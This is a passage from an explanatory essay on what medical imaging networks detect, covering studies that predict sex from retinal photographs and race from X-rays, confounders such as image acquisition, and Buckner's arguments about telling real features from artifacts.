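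Delavari and colleagues wanted to find out what such a network sees and whether people could learn to see it too. They did the following:

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes so that the network couldn't use diseases that are more common in one sex.
2. They used software to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, became sharper.
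3. They wrote down 14 measurable differences that these pictures suggested.
4. They measured them in 100 new photographs, where nine of the differences were significant.
5. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, where five were significant again.

Men's eyes had longer blood vessels than women's, with more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The differences in the disc were not confirmed, although a sharper disc had been one of the most consistent patterns in the altered pictures. Pictures of what a network responds to can suggest hypotheses, but someone has to check them against real eyes.

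The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, reading descriptions of the signs and practising on 50 pairs with feedback, and took the test again. A network's AUC is also its success rate on such pairs, so it can be compared directly with people's scores, although the people and networks saw different photographs.

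| Who judged | Pairs right before training | Pairs right after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, two test sets | | 66% and 73% |
| Korot and colleagues' network | | 93% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | | 97% |

Neither group did reliably better than guessing at first, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. This is what 1c predicts. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage, which Delavari and colleagues compare to research on sorting day-old chicks by sex. Novices in that research matched professionals once someone had explained a single distinguishing feature, so finding the sign may be harder than learning to use it.

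The individual signs are weak. In the 400 photographs, men's eyes had 349 branching points on average and women's had 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. If the numbers follow bell curves, someone who always chose the eye with more branching points as the man's would be right about 58% of the time. Using all five signs would give about 65% if they were independent, but they overlap heavily, since an eye with more branches also has more branching points. People did slightly better than that. They may have picked up further signs from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown clearer differences. Everyone received both the descriptions and the practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

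The remaining gap also matters for 1c. People did about as well as the small network whose signs they had learned, but far worse than the networks trained on larger collections. Delavari and colleagues describe work by Yamashita and colleagues, who reached 77.9% accuracy by combining about 40 retinal measurements chosen from clinical knowledge. The rest of the signal may be signs that nobody has described yet, or patterns too diffuse for people to use. Researchers could find out by deriving signs from a stronger network and teaching them to people.

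One of the five signs seems to be non-robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the area around the optic disc had an average brightness of 0.669 in men and 0.682 in women. Each average is 0.0065 from the midpoint between them, which is less than 2 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An adversary who could change every pixel by 2 levels could therefore make this sign point to the wrong sex on average. Yet the difference appeared in two separate sets of photographs, and the researchers included it in their training. Apparently, people can look for a real but non-robust feature once they know about it. This is one weak sign in one kind of image, so it doesn't show that the features behind adversarial examples are similar.

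### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. They say experts are not generally thought capable of this task, but that belief is weaker evidence than a test like the one the ophthalmologists took.

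The obvious explanations didn't account for the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a patient's recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave only about 0.65.

Damaging the images didn't remove the signal either. The AUC was still 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. *Reading Race*, the preprint of this work (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), also describes removing the broad areas of light and dark, leaving only fine texture. Networks trained on these images still predicted race well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

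The signal is therefore not delicate, even though people can't perceive it. Surviving noise and blurring doesn't quite make it robust in the formal sense, because an adversary who chooses the worst possible change does much more damage. In the earlier example with 10,000 faint coordinates, the label would also survive random noise, but an adversary could flip it.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran a test similar to the redundancy test proposed earlier, in which networks learn from half of each photograph. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine squares and trained a separate network on each square. The AUC for distinguishing white patients from others was 0.87 or 0.88 for the squares in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Removing any one square from the full image left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91.

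Most parts of an X-ray therefore contain a good deal of information about the label, although different squares may contain different cues. A signal that no expert can see may still be present nearly everywhere in an image, so under the redundancy reading, one can't infer from its invisibility that it is like the velocity of a single atom.

### What the X-ray networks may be using

Gichoya and colleagues couldn't identify any feature of the images that explained their result. They argue that local differences in how hospitals take X-rays aren't responsible, because the networks worked on images from other hospitals and on images from a single machine. But hospitals can share habits. For example, if staff everywhere are more likely to X-ray some groups of patients in bed, a network could learn to recognise that position at one hospital and use it at others.

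Later work gives this possibility some support. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter that found that technical settings, such as the view from which the X-ray is taken, contribute substantially to race prediction. They also cite work by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. Those counts depend on the patient's body, the exposure and how the machine processes the image, so any of these could explain the prediction.

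*RadDiff* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It presents a system that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ. The paper applies the system to a network trained on 15,000 chest X-rays and attributes the network's ability to predict race largely to non-biological confounders. But the system's developers were looking for confounders, so they may have been less likely to notice an anatomical difference.

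Sutariya and Petersen took networks trained to diagnose disease, froze them, and trained only a new final layer to predict race, to measure how much information about race each network had learned. The AUC was 0.64 on X-rays from the collection used in training and 0.62 on X-rays from another. Banerjee and colleagues had obtained 0.80 to 0.86 from a diagnostic network with a similar method. The studies differ in several ways, but Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and randomly altered the training images, two steps that earlier researchers had recommended for reducing bias.

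Cropping the X-rays to the lungs left the AUC at 0.64 on the first collection but lowered it to 0.59 on the second. It hardly affected diagnosis. A test on the first collection alone would have missed the drop, so a feature's success on new images from the same source is poor evidence of how well it will work elsewhere.

Glocker and colleagues found that diagnostic X-ray networks encoded about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. General-purpose visual features seem enough to pick up the signal. That makes it less likely that the X-ray networks developed a special concept that people lack, and more likely that they found new cues to a category people already had.

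### Buckner on artifacts

A feature that predicts well may still be an artifact. Buckner raised this general problem using the example of lens flare, and the dispute over X-rays is another example.

He gives another example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, he used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him migraine auras, which are jagged patterns that spread across the field of vision. He had them nowhere else in the country, so an aura always meant he was in that forest. But the light and his visual cortex produced the aura, which was not a feature of the forest.

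Buckner thinks the problem matters for science because machines may depend on such features where they outperform people. By 2020, AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, had beaten the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Other research suggested that networks may predict these shapes from "interaction fingerprints" distributed along the whole protein. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble non-robust features. Biologists might give up accurate predictions if they rejected every feature they couldn't understand, or build theories on artifacts if they trusted all of them.

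Whether a signal counts as an artifact also depends on the research question. If X-ray networks are detecting how staff position patients, that signal is an artifact in a study of anatomy, but it could be the main finding in a study of unequal treatment in hospitals.

Buckner suggests classifying the features and tracing each kind to the design choices that produce it. Engineers, for example, traced the checkerboard patterns that once appeared in computer-generated images to the step size the networks used when enlarging an image, and found ways to reduce the patterns. Buckner also advises varying the networks' design, an idea he takes from sociology, where researchers trust an answer more if several very different methods produce it.

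Finally, he suggests intervening on the feature to see what else changes. Medicine that prevented his auras would not have changed the forest. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, similarly argue that people can learn from trained models by combining explanation tools with causal reasoning.

Buckner accepts that this requirement may be too strict for some sciences. It is too strict for the retina, because the blood vessels are real even though lengthening them wouldn't change someone's sex. A fairer test is whether changing the eye changes the prediction. Korot and colleagues' data come close to a natural experiment of this kind, because the network did worse on eyes with diseased foveas.

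### Persistence and further predictions

Buckner's suggestions and the medical cases point to a practical test of whether a feature persists across cameras, datasets and senses, and whether it supports predictions about anything besides the label.

Some well-known medical signals fail the first part. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical imaging, describes networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 but had learned to recognise which institution an image came from. Another group found the same problem with pneumonia. Such a network can do well on new images from the same institutions, but there is no reason to expect it to work at one where sick and healthy patients are X-rayed in the same way.

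*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes work by Munk and colleagues, who trained networks to predict sex from retinal images. The AUC was 0.80 for ordinary photographs. For optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the retina in depth, it was 0.84 for single cross-sections and 0.90 for whole volumes. This is good evidence that men's and women's retinas differ, but the networks may have relied on different features in each kind of image. To show that one feature persists, researchers would have to measure it in the same eyes with both instruments and check that the measurements agree.

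A feature can be real even if it appears in only some kinds of image. *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (2022) reports that networks couldn't predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart as accurately as other networks had from X-rays. The success they did have seemed to come from predicting known confounders. This weakens the case for a bodily difference that every instrument would reveal. But ultrasound shows different tissue in a different way, and might miss something that X-rays record.

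The second part of the test is harder to pass. A watermark on an agency's dog photographs predicts the label and nothing else about dogs. Poplin and colleagues' networks predicted a patient's age to within about three years, and also predicted blood pressure and major cardiac events. But the networks used partly different anatomy for each prediction, so these results don't show that any one feature supports several predictions.

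Later work by Delavari and colleagues' group on diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, offers a more specific candidate. VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026), an article from a research institute in Vancouver, describes a network that predicted the sex of patients with the disease. The network focused on the macula, the central part of the retina, in women and on the optic disc and blood vessels in men. Networks trained on healthy eyes had not shown this pattern. The article suggests that women may be at higher risk of macular oedema, a swelling that can cause blindness. If studies of patients confirmed this, a pattern found while predicting sex would have led to a correct prediction about illness.

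Nearly all these networks learned from labels that people had chosen. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that medical networks in general, when trained with supervision, can find only what experts have defined in advance. So these networks may reveal a new cue to sex or race but are unlikely to reveal a new concept.

Methods that look for abnormalities without such labels are better suited to that. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) conclude that these methods can find signs of retinal disease that specialists already use. This is modest evidence for convergence, because nobody had to mark those signs in the images first. However, the methods work best on signs with strong contrast and clear outlines, which people would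 be most likely to have noticed already. Wittmann and colleagues treat the discovery of new signs mainly as future work.

The features behind adversarial examples have passed only an easy version of the test. They predict labels on new photographs from the same collections, but those that supervised networks use are much less useful to networks trained in other ways. In a harder version, researchers would photograph the same dog with two cameras, as suggested earlier, and then check whether the feature predicts anything else about the dog, such as its age. If *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* is right that many of these features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a cat's whiskers, they should appear in photographs from any camera that can resolve those parts.
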